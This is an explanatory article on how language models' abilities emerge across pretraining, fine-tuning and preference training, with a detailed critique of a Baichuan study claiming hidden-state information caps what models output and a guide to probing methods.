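# Where language models get their capabilities in pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF, and whether their internal representations limit what they can say

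## The training stages and the path from hidden state to word

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a corpus of trillions of words, mostly from the web. All later training is called post-training, and it turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

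A language model computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can often recover the right answer to a question from them even when the model's words are wrong. Yan, Li and colleagues studied this pattern in Baichuan, a series of Chinese-English models, in *Exploring the LLM Journey from Cognition to Expression with Linear Representations* (2024). They made the strong claim that pretraining lays down the information, post-training mostly improves its expression, and the information inside the model sets an upper bound on what the model can express. Judging that claim requires knowing how a list of numbers becomes a word and what each training stage changes.

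### From prompt to next word

Suppose the prompt is "Is Paris in France? Answer yes or no." A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in an embedding matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. In the models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), each vector has 4,096 numbers in the version with 7 billion parameters and 5,120 in the version with 32 billion. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its training data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage of training, which makes it unusually easy to study stage by stage.

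The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller Olmo 3 and 64 in the larger. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. For each position, the attention block computes a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it. The weights depend on how well the vectors at two positions match, under matrices that the model learned in training. The feed-forward block treats each position separately, with one matrix multiplication, a non-linear function on every resulting number, and a second multiplication. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present both blocks as additions. Neither block overwrites the vector; it computes an update and adds it on:

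state after layer *l* = state after layer *l* − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update

The running sum is called the *residual stream*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which components at different layers and positions can affect one another. A *hidden state* is the value of that sum at one token position and one layer.

In these "decoder-only" models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "Paris" cannot reflect that "France" follows. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, so researchers looking for an answer inside the model usually look there.

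After the last layer, a single matrix called the output layer turns the last hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the hidden state by each token's own vector in the matrix, number by number, and adds up the products to get that token's score (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to give probabilities. A decoding rule uses these probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model appends the token to the prompt and repeats the process.

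A toy model shows how an answer can get lost at this last step. Its vocabulary has three words, and each hidden state has two numbers. After the Paris prompt, its last hidden state is (2, 1).

| Token | Vector in the output layer | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.245 |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.090 |
| the | (1.5, 0) | 3 | 0.665 |

The hidden state gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, but under greedy decoding the model outputs "the", which scores higher than both. An experimenter who compares only the scores of "yes" and "no" will mark the question as correct, while one who reads the output will mark it as wrong. Changing the vector for "the" to (0.5, 0) lowers its score to 1 and raises the probability of "yes" to 0.576. The model then answers correctly, although the hidden state is unchanged.

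The decoding rule also affects whether an answer appears. Eight samples from the original toy model contain at least one "yes" about 89% of the time. Ettinger and colleagues evaluate their post-trained models at a temperature of 0.6, which divides every score by 0.6 before the softmax. In the toy model, this would cut the chance of "yes" on a single draw from 0.245 to 0.154. None of this shows that real models lose answers in the output layer. They may lose them in earlier layers, and a real output layer also has its own limit, because it maps a few thousand numbers to a much larger vocabulary.

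### What each stage optimises

Pretraining minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. Every position in every document is a training example. Olmo 3 then went through two more rounds of training with the same objective but different data. The first, called "midtraining", used selected mathematics, code and question-answering text, and the second extended training to long documents. The result is the base model. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data, so the base model had seen the question-and-answer format before post-training began. Crediting a base model's abilities to pretraining therefore requires first checking whether its training included this kind of data.

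Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains on prompts paired with desired responses. The loss usually counts only the response tokens. This gives the model a target for each response token, but no information about how much worse another response would be.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. Human labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number, so that the difference between two responses' rewards would match the log odds that a labeller would prefer the first to the second. Finally, the language model generated responses, the reward model scored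 them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Left alone, this process would wander off to odd text that happens to score well. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

average reward − β × KL(model in training, SFT model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

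The optimal model for this objective gives each response its probability under the SFT model multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the toy model, suppose each word is a whole response, with a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for the rest. At β = 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.245 to 0.705. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05 in most of its PPO runs, which would make the multiplier for "yes" about 485 million. The optimum therefore only reweights responses that the SFT model could already produce, but the reweighting can be enormous. With that multiplier, a response with a starting probability of one in a trillion would still be rare, at roughly one in two thousand.

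Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around, so that the reward of a response becomes β times the logarithm of a ratio: its probability under the model in training over its probability under the reference model. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, writing p for the model in training and q for the reference, the loss is

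−log σ( β log[p(A)/q(A)] − β log[p(B)/q(B)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises A relative to B, and pushes harder where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Nothing in the mathematics requires a human judge. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

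Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as a deterministic, rule-based verifier. In Olmo 3, the mathematics verifier compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0, and the code verifier runs test cases. The label "verifiable" is not entirely accurate, since the same training run also included general chat, which another language model graded. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and each response is judged by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all the responses earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing. With groups of eight, the toy model would get a usable signal from about 89% of groups on the Paris question, compared with fewer than 1% for a model that found the right answer once in a thousand tries.

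Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty so that updates would be less restricted. This form of RLVR still limits the size of each step, but unlike the RLHF objective, its objective does not keep the model near its starting point.

| Stage | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | started from GPT-3 | 5.93 trillion tokens, then 150 billion of selected text |
| SFT | about 13,000 prompts | about 2.27 million examples |
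| Preference data | 33,000 prompts, for the reward model | 200,000 prompts, for DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts, with PPO | about 105,000 prompts, with RLVR |

The imbalance is larger still in the Baichuan study, where Yan and colleagues pretrained on up to 3.2 trillion tokens and ran SFT for four epochs of 1 million tokens each. But prompt counts understate the scale of reinforcement learning. Responses in the Olmo 3 reasoning runs averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so one response to each of 105,000 prompts comes to over a billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine, and the team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors.

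The stages do not always come in the same order. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the chat version of Olmo 3 branches off after SFT on reasoning examples and then goes through a second SFT, so "the SFT checkpoint" can mean two different models. Another branch skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR directly to the base model.

### When an ability appears, and what might cap it

The Baichuan claim has two parts, one about when each ability appears and one about whether the ability inside the model limits the ability in its output. Checking the first part requires running the same test on successive checkpoints while changing as little else as possible between them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this with intermediate checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 200 billion tokens, putting each one through the same SFT and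 the same reinforcement learning. Only the amount of pretraining differed, so a difference between the final models points to pretraining, whereas comparing two companies' finished models could not isolate its effect.

Testing whether hidden states limit what a model can say requires two measurements. *Hidden-state accuracy* is how often a stated method can read the right answer from the hidden states. The usual method is a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input while the model stays fixed. *Output accuracy* is how often the model gives the right answer in words, under a stated prompt and decoding rule. The *expression gap* is hidden-state accuracy minus output accuracy. The claim that hidden states cap the output can mean at least four things, and Yan and colleagues move between them. They define the internal ability as information, measure it with a linear readout,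 and argue from both question-by-question agreement and average accuracy.

In any language model, the next-token probabilities cannot carry more total information about the right answer than the last hidden state does, because they are a function of that state. This limit explains very little, since information in this sense can be present before the model has computed anything. The text of an arithmetic problem, for example, already determines the answer. The limit also doesn't apply to a hidden state from an earlier layer at the same position, because later attention blocks can still bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt.

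A more useful version is that the best linear probe on the last hidden state must do at least as well as the model's one-word answers to the same questions. In the toy model, "yes" scores higher than "no" whenever the first number in the hidden state exceeds the second, and that comparison is itself a linear probe, with weights (1, −1). A probe fitted on limited data may still fall short of the best one. The guarantee does not extend to middle layers, since the feed-forward blocks that follow are non-linear and can separate cases that no linear probe on that layer separates. It also does not cover a model that writes out its reasoning first, because the final answer then depends on hidden states that did not exist when the prompt ended.

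The strictest reading of the claim that internal representations limit what a model can say is that the output is wrong on every question the probe gets wrong. A single question that the output reliably gets right and the probe gets wrong would refute this. Average accuracy cannot establish it, because the probe and the output may be right on different questions. If the probe is right on 80 questions out of 100 and the output on 75, the output could still be right on all 20 questions that the probe gets wrong.

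The cap could also apply only to average accuracy, meaning that output accuracy over a whole set of questions never exceeds hidden-state accuracy. A cap on each question would guarantee this, but an average cap still allows the model to answer some questions correctly that the probe gets wrong. Measurement choices can also easily create or remove an average cap by accident. A weaker probe lowers the measured hidden-state accuracy, while a better prompt, or counting a question as correct if any of eight samples is right, raises output accuracy.

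## The Baichuan study: both measures through all three stages

Yan and colleagues tested two Baichuan models, with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about science, everyday knowledge and reading passages. They evaluated checkpoints throughout pretraining, then put the 33-billion-parameter model through SFT and RLHF, starting from its checkpoint at 3.0 trillion tokens. They measured hidden-state accuracy and output accuracy on the same benchmarks but with quite different procedures, and those differences matter a lot for interpreting the results.

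### Reading an answer from the hidden states

The hidden-state test, which Yan and colleagues call Algorithm 1, turns each four-choice question into four prompts. Each prompt contains the question and one choice, then asks the model to answer "correct or wrong". The researchers run each prompt through the network and record the last token's hidden state at every layer, ignoring whatever the model would write next.

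They then look for a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of vectors spreads out most. They compute one direction per layer from the training questions, and use the labels for right and wrong answers only afterwards, to determine whether right answers tend to lie at the high or low end.

On a test question, the method projects the four hidden states onto that direction, which gives one number per choice. If higher numbers indicate right answers and the numbers are 0.2, 1.4, −0.6 and 0.5, the method picks the second choice. Yan and colleagues calculate the accuracy at every layer and report the highest.

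The direction of greatest spread need not track correctness in general. It plausibly does here because the prompt puts each hidden state at a point where the next word should be "correct" or "wrong", and much of the variation between the states may reflect which word is coming. The method also compares the choices only with each other, so a model that would label all four correct can still score perfectly if the right one lies furthest along the direction.

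Using labels to fix the direction's sign takes very little information from them, since it is one yes-or-no decision per layer. Picking the best layer on the test questions is a bigger problem. The 33-billion-parameter model has 60 layers, and the more layers there are to choose from, the more likely one is to do well by luck. If 30 layers all had a true accuracy of 78% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 83% on a test of 300 questions. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers make similar errors, but picking the layer this way can only raise the measured hidden-state accuracy. Choosing the layer on separate questions would have removed the inflation.

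### Reading an answer from the words

In the output test, Yan and colleagues give the model the question with the four numbered choices and ask it to choose one. The model writes up to 2,048 tokens, and they compare its response with the reference answer. They sample at a temperature of 1.2, which makes the token probabilities more even, and exclude the least probable tokens.

Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 lowers the output's expected score whenever the right token is the model's first choice. In the toy model from the previous section, the probability of "yes" was 0.576 after the change to the vector for "the". Greedy decoding would answer "yes" every time, while sampling at 1.2 would do so only 53.5% of the time. The hidden-state test involves no such randomness, because it always takes the choice with the most extreme projection.

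Sampling does not explain the whole gap. Yan and colleagues also ran a standard evaluation program that compares the probabilities the model gives to each option, instead of having it generate text freely. Through pretraining, those scores followed a similar curve to hidden-state accuracy but remained lower.

### What changed at each stage

Early in pretraining, hidden-state accuracy was around 25% for both models, the rate expected from random guessing among four choices. It rose quickly and then levelled off, at about 2.4 trillion tokens for the larger model and 1.5 trillion for the smaller one, which settled at a lower accuracy. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models were nearing their limits. This is hard to judge for the larger model because its run ended at 3.2 trillion tokens, less than half a doubling after its accuracy levelled off. An ability that improved a little with each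 doubling of data would also look nearly flat over that stretch. The smaller model's plateau lasted for slightly more than a full doubling, which is better evidence of a limit.

The pretrained model's words were much less accurate than its hidden states, and one example in the paper shows why. The question was which of four technologies is the most recent: the cellular telephone, the television, the refrigerator or the airplane. Instead of answering, the checkpoint at 2.4 trillion tokens produced what looks like the instructions for an online quiz, and the one at 3 trillion wrote more exam questions, starting with how the Incas carried messages. After three epochs of SFT, the model answered but chose the airplane, even though it dated cellular phones to the 1980s and airplanes to the beginning of the twentieth century. It answered correctly after the fourth epoch and again after PPO.

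A base model can therefore score low on output because it didn't respond to the prompt as a question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised output accuracy, but it stayed well below hidden-state accuracy.

Yan and colleagues give the pretraining results on these benchmarks only as curves. Their table starts at the second epoch of SFT. All figures below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Hidden state: SFT epoch 2 | SFT epoch 4 | PPO | Words: SFT epoch 2 | SFT epoch 4 | PPO |
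|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 78.59 | 78.92 | 82.60 | 65.88 | 76.51 | 78.26 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 92.40 | 92.98 | 92.63 | 81.13 | 88.22 | 87.92 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday concepts) | 76.98 | 77.39 | 77.23 | 54.60 | 65.98 | 66.75 |
| OpenBookQA (general knowledge) | 75.20 | 74.00 | 73.20 | 53.51 | 63.53 | 61.52 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 79.42 | 74.00 | 80.10 | 68.72 | 78.94 | 77.01 |

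The CommonSenseQA results fit the study's account best. Between the second SFT epoch and the end of PPO, hidden-state accuracy barely changed, from 76.98% to 77.23%, while output accuracy rose from 54.60% to 66.75%. The expression gap fell from 22.4 points to 10.5. On ARC-Challenge, the gap fell from 12.7 points to 4.3, even though hidden-state accuracy rose by four points. On OpenBookQA, hidden-state accuracy dropped by two points and output accuracy rose by eight, which left a gap of 11.7 points.

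Almost all of the improvement in output accuracy came during SFT. Compared with the fourth SFT epoch, PPO raised accuracy by 1.75 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.77 on CommonSenseQA, and lowered it by 0.30 on ARC-Easy and 2.01 on OpenBookQA. Yan and colleagues used 300 questions for ARC-Challenge and 500 for OpenBookQA, so the accuracies on both have standard errors of more than two points. These results don't show that RLHF improved the model's answers.

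The RACE results contain at least one probable misprint. At the fourth SFT epoch, output accuracy (78.94%) is higher than hidden-state accuracy (74.00%), although Yan and colleagues state that output accuracy never exceeded hidden-state accuracy. Their figure for how often the two measures would agree by chance at this checkpoint, 0.6563, doesn't follow from those two accuracies. It does follow from a hidden-state accuracy of 78.94% and an output accuracy of 77.01%, the figure printed for PPO. The PPO entry fails the same check, so it is safer to leave RACE out. The paper also lists 1,172 test questions for ARC-Challenge and 1,140 for CommonSenseQA, but the table uses 300 and 1,221, probably because the results come from a different split of each benchmark.

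Yan and colleagues also counted how often the hidden-state test gave different results on the same question for two successive checkpoints. Disagreement fell during pretraining, rose when SFT began, fell again, and rose slightly after RLHF. SFT therefore changed which questions the hidden states got right, although the average stayed stable because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### The HalluQA comparison and "Theorem 4.1"

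The widest gap in the study comes from HalluQA, a Chinese dataset that tests whether models make things up. For this dataset, Yan and colleagues replaced PCA with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which uses labelled examples to find the flat boundary that best separates two groups. They trained it to tell right answers from wrong ones using hidden states from HalluQA's 240 training items, and tested it on the other 63. The figures below for the pretrained model come from the HTML version of the paper.

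| | Pretrained | SFT epoch 2 | SFT epoch 3 | SFT epoch 4 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on hidden states | 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Generated answer | 0.0607 | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.513 | 0.563 |

In the top row, a linear classifier could separate right from wrong answers about as well before SFT as after it. This is some of the study's best evidence about when the model acquired the information the classifier relied on, because it was already there at the end of pretraining.

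The difference between the rows is harder to interpret because the tasks differ. The SVM classifies a supplied answer as right or wrong, and guessing would be correct half the time if the two were equally common. The model has to produce a response that matches the reference.

Yan and colleagues also added the 240 training items to the SFT data. In one way this is fair, since the SVM had learned from the same items. But it means that the jump from 0.06 to 0.49 happened in a model that had just practised on HalluQA, and nobody can tell from this experiment how far ordinary SFT would have taken it. The later rise from 0.493 to 0.563 amounts to four or five questions out of 63, which could easily be chance. (None of the figures in the table corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 63. The scoring may have involved several answers per question, but Yan and colleagues do not explain it.)

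The paper offers the comparison as support for its Theorem 4.1. According to the theorem, the expression gap arises because the step from prompt to hidden state has "superior mapping efficiency" compared with the step from hidden state to token, and because hidden states are easier to separate with a linear boundary than tokens are. The paper does not define mapping efficiency, or explain what a linear boundary between tokens would be, given that tokens are entries in a vocabulary and not points in a space. It also gives no proof, so the "theorem" is a hypothesis. The only evidence for it is that a classifier on the hidden states beat the generated answers, which is the gap it was supposed to explain.

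### Swapping the output layer

If the information is already in the hidden states after pretraining, SFT might improve the answers by changing the output layer. To test this, Yan and colleagues multiplied the same hidden state by each checkpoint's output matrix. For each HalluQA prompt, that state was the average of the last hidden states of 33-billion-parameter checkpoints from all three stages. They then applied the softmax and used KL divergence to measure how much the resulting probabilities differed between checkpoints. Per million tokens of training data, the output layer changed more during SFT and RLHF than late in pretraining. They concluded that SFT in particular strengthens the model's ability to express what it already encodes.

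This result depends largely on dividing by the amount of training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two pretraining checkpoints 600 billion tokens apart differ by a KL divergence of 0.6, and that an SFT epoch of 1 million tokens produces a divergence of 0.001. The SFT change is then a thousand times larger per million tokens, but 600 times smaller in total. The per-token rate shows that SFT data moves the output layer efficiently, but not how much of the final matrix is due to SFT.

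KL divergence also measures how far the probabilities moved, whether or not they moved towards the right answer. In the toy model, the change to the vector for "the" that rescued "yes" gives a divergence of 0.47. Making the same change in reverse ruins the answer and gives a similar divergence of 0.43.

A more direct test would feed the pretrained model's hidden states into the SFT model's output layer and measure accuracy. If accuracy rose to the SFT model's level, the output layer would be enough to explain the improvement. If it hardly rose, the important changes would lie in earlier layers. Yan and colleagues report no such test, and the averaged hidden state they used does not belong to any real model. Their layer-by-layer curves also suggest that changes in earlier layers matter. On two benchmarks, the pretrained model's hidden-state accuracy dips at the final layer, and SFT and RLHF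 help repair the dip. Changing the output layer could not have done this, because it comes after the hidden states being measured.

### When both tests set the same task

The study's biggest weakness is that its two tests are different tasks. In one, the model judges whether a single answer is right. In the other, it sees all four choices at once, so it can rule some out, but it must also pick one and write it in a form that matches the reference. Either difference could change the size of the gap.

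Researchers who have since used the same task for both measurements have still found gaps. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares a linear probe with the model's stated judgement of whether the same candidate answer is valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, and the stated judgement 50%, no better than chance. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own answers when asked to classify queries by the capabilities they require, using three labels per query. Only the probe got all three labels right in 29.6% of queries, while only the model's answer did in 3.6%.

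So a gap could have sources other than different tasks. But these comparisons are also uneven, because a probe learns from a whole training set, while the Llama model had only four examples in its prompt. Some of the probe's advantage may come from learning where the boundaries between the categories lie. This objection applies less to Algorithm 1, which uses labels only to decide the sign of each direction.

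Yan and colleagues could have matched the tasks without training anything new. In each of their four hidden-state prompts, they already ask the model for "correct" or "wrong". They could have subtracted the model's score for "wrong" from its score for "correct" and picked the choice with the largest difference. This would have given an answer from the output layer to the same prompts, so any remaining gap could not have come from the wording, the sampling or the need to write out a choice.

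Recognising an answer can also be much easier than producing one. *Inside-Out* (2025) drew 1,000 samples for each of a set of factual questions and examined cases where the right answer never appeared. When the researchers added that answer to the candidates by hand, a probe in some cases ranked it above every wrong one. This kind of failure could contribute to the HalluQA gap if the model had to produce the answer unaided. It can't explain the gaps on the other benchmarks, where the prompt included the right answer.

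Answer format also affects measured accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an apparent 3.0-point loss in commonsense accuracy that showed up in all 12 fine-tuned versions tested. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and told the models to reply with only a letter, the loss became a 1.7-point gain, and they withdrew the claim. The letter-only format was not more reliable in general, since it pushed the base model below chance on logic questions. A format effect of this size would be large enough to produce or hide every change in output accuracy that PPO made in the Baichuan study.

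### Which conclusions hold up

The claim that pretraining builds most of the hidden-state accuracy holds up for these models. Accuracy started at chance and was at least 75% on every benchmark by the second SFT epoch. The 2 million tokens of SFT probably contributed little to that increase, and the HalluQA classifier did equally well without any SFT. But the study shows only that a very small amount of SFT, one token for every 750,000 in pretraining, left average hidden-state accuracy roughly unchanged. A much larger run, or one with new factual material, might change it.

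There is strong evidence that SFT improves the model's output. On the benchmarks other than RACE, output accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points from the second epoch to the fourth. The output-layer swap does not establish where in the model this improvement came from. The evidence that RLHF improves output is not strong.

On the four benchmarks without suspect entries, output accuracy stayed below hidden-state accuracy at every checkpoint in the table, as it would if hidden states limited the output. However, choosing the best layer on the test questions raised hidden-state accuracy, and sampling at a high temperature probably lowered output accuracy. When Yan and colleagues gave the model eight attempts at each question and counted any success, its output accuracy matched its hidden-state accuracy. They took this as a hint that hidden-state accuracy is an upper bound, but output accuracy might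 have exceeded it with more attempts.

No independent replication seems to have appeared, and outsiders cannot run an exact one because the 33-billion-parameter model is closed. Baichuan (2023) publicly released base and chat versions of Baichuan 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. Outsiders could run both tests on those models and add the matched comparison of "correct" and "wrong" that the original study lacks.

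## Measuring what the hidden states contain

Anyone rerunning the Baichuan hidden-state test on an open model has to choose what to read, which token and layer to read it from, and what kind of reader to use. These choices can plausibly shift hidden-state accuracy by several points, and some of the gaps in the Baichuan table are smaller than five points.

### The procedure

The experimenter first picks a property with a clear label, such as whether a given choice is correct, rather than one without, such as whether the model knows the answer. The experimenter then runs the prompts through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the hidden states at a chosen token position, usually the last. The saved positions are worth checking by hand. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) probed the written reasoning of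 two Qwen3 models, and in about half of the reasoning traces, the state used for the final step came from an earlier step.

Next, the experimenter splits the data by question, so that the four hidden states Algorithm 1 produces for each question, one per choice, stay in the same set. If the state for the right choice goes into the training set and the other three into the test set, a probe can label those three as wrong just by recognising the question. A common method, used in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), is to fit a logistic regression at each layer on 80% of the data and test it on the remaining 20%. When each problem has several states, this is safe only if the split keeps them together.

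Probing requires three groups of questions, because the experimenter has to choose a layer as well as fit and test the probe. The experimenter fits the probe on the training questions, chooses the layer and any other settings on the development questions, and uses the test questions only at the end. Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 by how well a probe at each layer predicted whether the final answer was correct. They made this choice without looking at the labels they cared about most, which recorded how each piece of reasoning had failed.

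The simplest control is a classifier that doesn't use the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained one on eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. They compared it with the hidden-state probe by AUROC, the chance that a random correct trace gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. The probe reached 0.81 for both models, while the text classifier reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. They had decided in advance to credit the hidden states only if the probe led by at least 0.05, so the probe failed the test, although 0.81 looks good on its own. The equivalent control for the Baichuan benchmarks would be a classifier given the wording of the choices without the question, since right answers may differ from wrong ones in length or style.

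Finally, the experimenter treats each question as one observation when reporting uncertainty. At 80% accuracy, 300 questions give a standard error of about 2.3 points. Counting the 1,200 hidden states from those questions as separate observations would halve the standard error without adding evidence.

### Linear and nonlinear readers

Suppose the hidden states for right answers are (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and those for wrong answers are (5, −1) and (−5, −1). The first number might reflect the length of the answer. PCA picks the first axis because the states spread out most along it, and splitting the states along that axis classifies only half of the answers correctly. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the two numbers into a probability that the answer is right. Because it learns the weights from the labels, it uses the second number and classifies every answer correctly.

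A failure of PCA is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. A success with PCA is more informative than a success with a trained logistic probe, because the probe can learn much more from the labels. HalluQA has 240 training items, while a hidden state has thousands of numbers. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split 240 points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only the probe's accuracy on new questions is therefore useful evidence, and experimenters usually penalise large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

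A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, often called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that can separate groups that no flat boundary can. For example, if each hidden state were a single number, with right answers at 0 and wrong ones at −2 and 2, any single cut-off would misclassify at least one of the three positions, but a network that can square the number would separate right from wrong.

### Usable information

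The last example contains all the information needed to label every state, but a linear reader can't get at it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family of readers V, such as all logistic regressions. Let H(label | state) be the lowest average value of −log₂(probability given to the true label) that any reader in V can achieve when it sees the state. Let H(label) be the lowest value when the reader sees nothing. Then

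usable information = H(label) − H(label | state)

For example, four equally likely states might lie at −2, 0, 0 and 2, with the two at 0 labelled "right". Without seeing the state, a reader does best by giving each label a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit. The best logistic regression does no better, because any slope that improves predictions on one side worsens them at least as much on the other. The best slope is therefore zero, and the usable information is 0 bits. If V also includes readers that square the number first, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, and the usable information is 1 bit.

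Accuracy can look good even when usable information is zero. A cut-off at 1 labels three of the four states correctly, but usable information penalises confident mistakes, and a logistic regression provides no basis for confidence in those labels. In a more ordinary case, where a yes-or-no property has equally common labels, a probe that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence captures about 0.28 of the 1 bit available.

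If a feed-forward block squares the number, a linear reader can get 1 bit of usable information from the next layer's hidden state, though it could get none from the previous one. This processing cannot increase the total information. Xu and colleagues compare it to decrypting a message, which lets a reader with limited computing power use information that was already there. Hidden-state accuracy can therefore rise from layer to layer without new input, and it can fall if a later layer makes the information harder to read.

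Yan and colleagues describe the information in the hidden states as an upper bound on the output, but this bound has no definite value until they specify the type of probe used to measure it. A linear probe and an MLP can give different bounds for the same states. Using the largest possible family of probes doesn't solve the problem, because a more flexible family needs more data to give a reliable estimate and may compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the states.

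### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many directions the hidden states use, with no reference to any property. It starts from the share of the total spread that lies along each direction, p₁, p₂ and so on, and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of 0.25 give exactly 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is 2.56.

The effective rank depends heavily on how "spread" is measured. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) credits the formula to Roy and Vetterli and computes the shares from singular values, which behave like standard deviations. Others use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are variances. Singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give the shares above, but the corresponding variances are in the ratio 49 to 1 to 1 to 1, which lowers the effective rank to 1.33.

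The two versions can give very different results in real models. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured both at the middle layer of a small Qwen3 model whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers. The version based on variances gave 1.06 and the one based on singular values gave about 120. A single direction carried 99.5% of the variance, and when Wang scaled every token's vector to the same length, the variance-based figure rose to 309. A direction like that would also dominate PCA. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, describe outliers of this kind at the first token of a text. Algorithm 1 probably avoids them because it uses only the last token, but averaging over tokens may include them.

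Effective rank cannot replace a probe. Swapping every "right" label for "wrong", or shuffling the labels at random, doesn't change it, so it can't show whether the hidden states encode the answers. A high effective rank also doesn't reliably indicate a better model. When Wang overtrained the model on eight repeated examples, its loss on new text was 75% higher than in a healthy run, and its effective rank was nearly twice as high.

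### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task whose answers the language model could not have learned. They trained probes on ELMo, an early pretrained language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

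A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Judged only by their scores on the real tags, the linear probe and the MLP would have seemed equally good evidence about ELMo.

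Control tasks need some adaptation for question answering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If the test questions are new and each gets its own random label, every probe will score at chance, even if it memorises well. The random labels have to be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test sets, as words do in Hewitt and Liang's version. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the position of a state within the model's reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Against the second control, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity, with average AUROC advantages of 0.284 for a Llama model and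 0.263 for a Qwen model, so those probes used information beyond a state's position.

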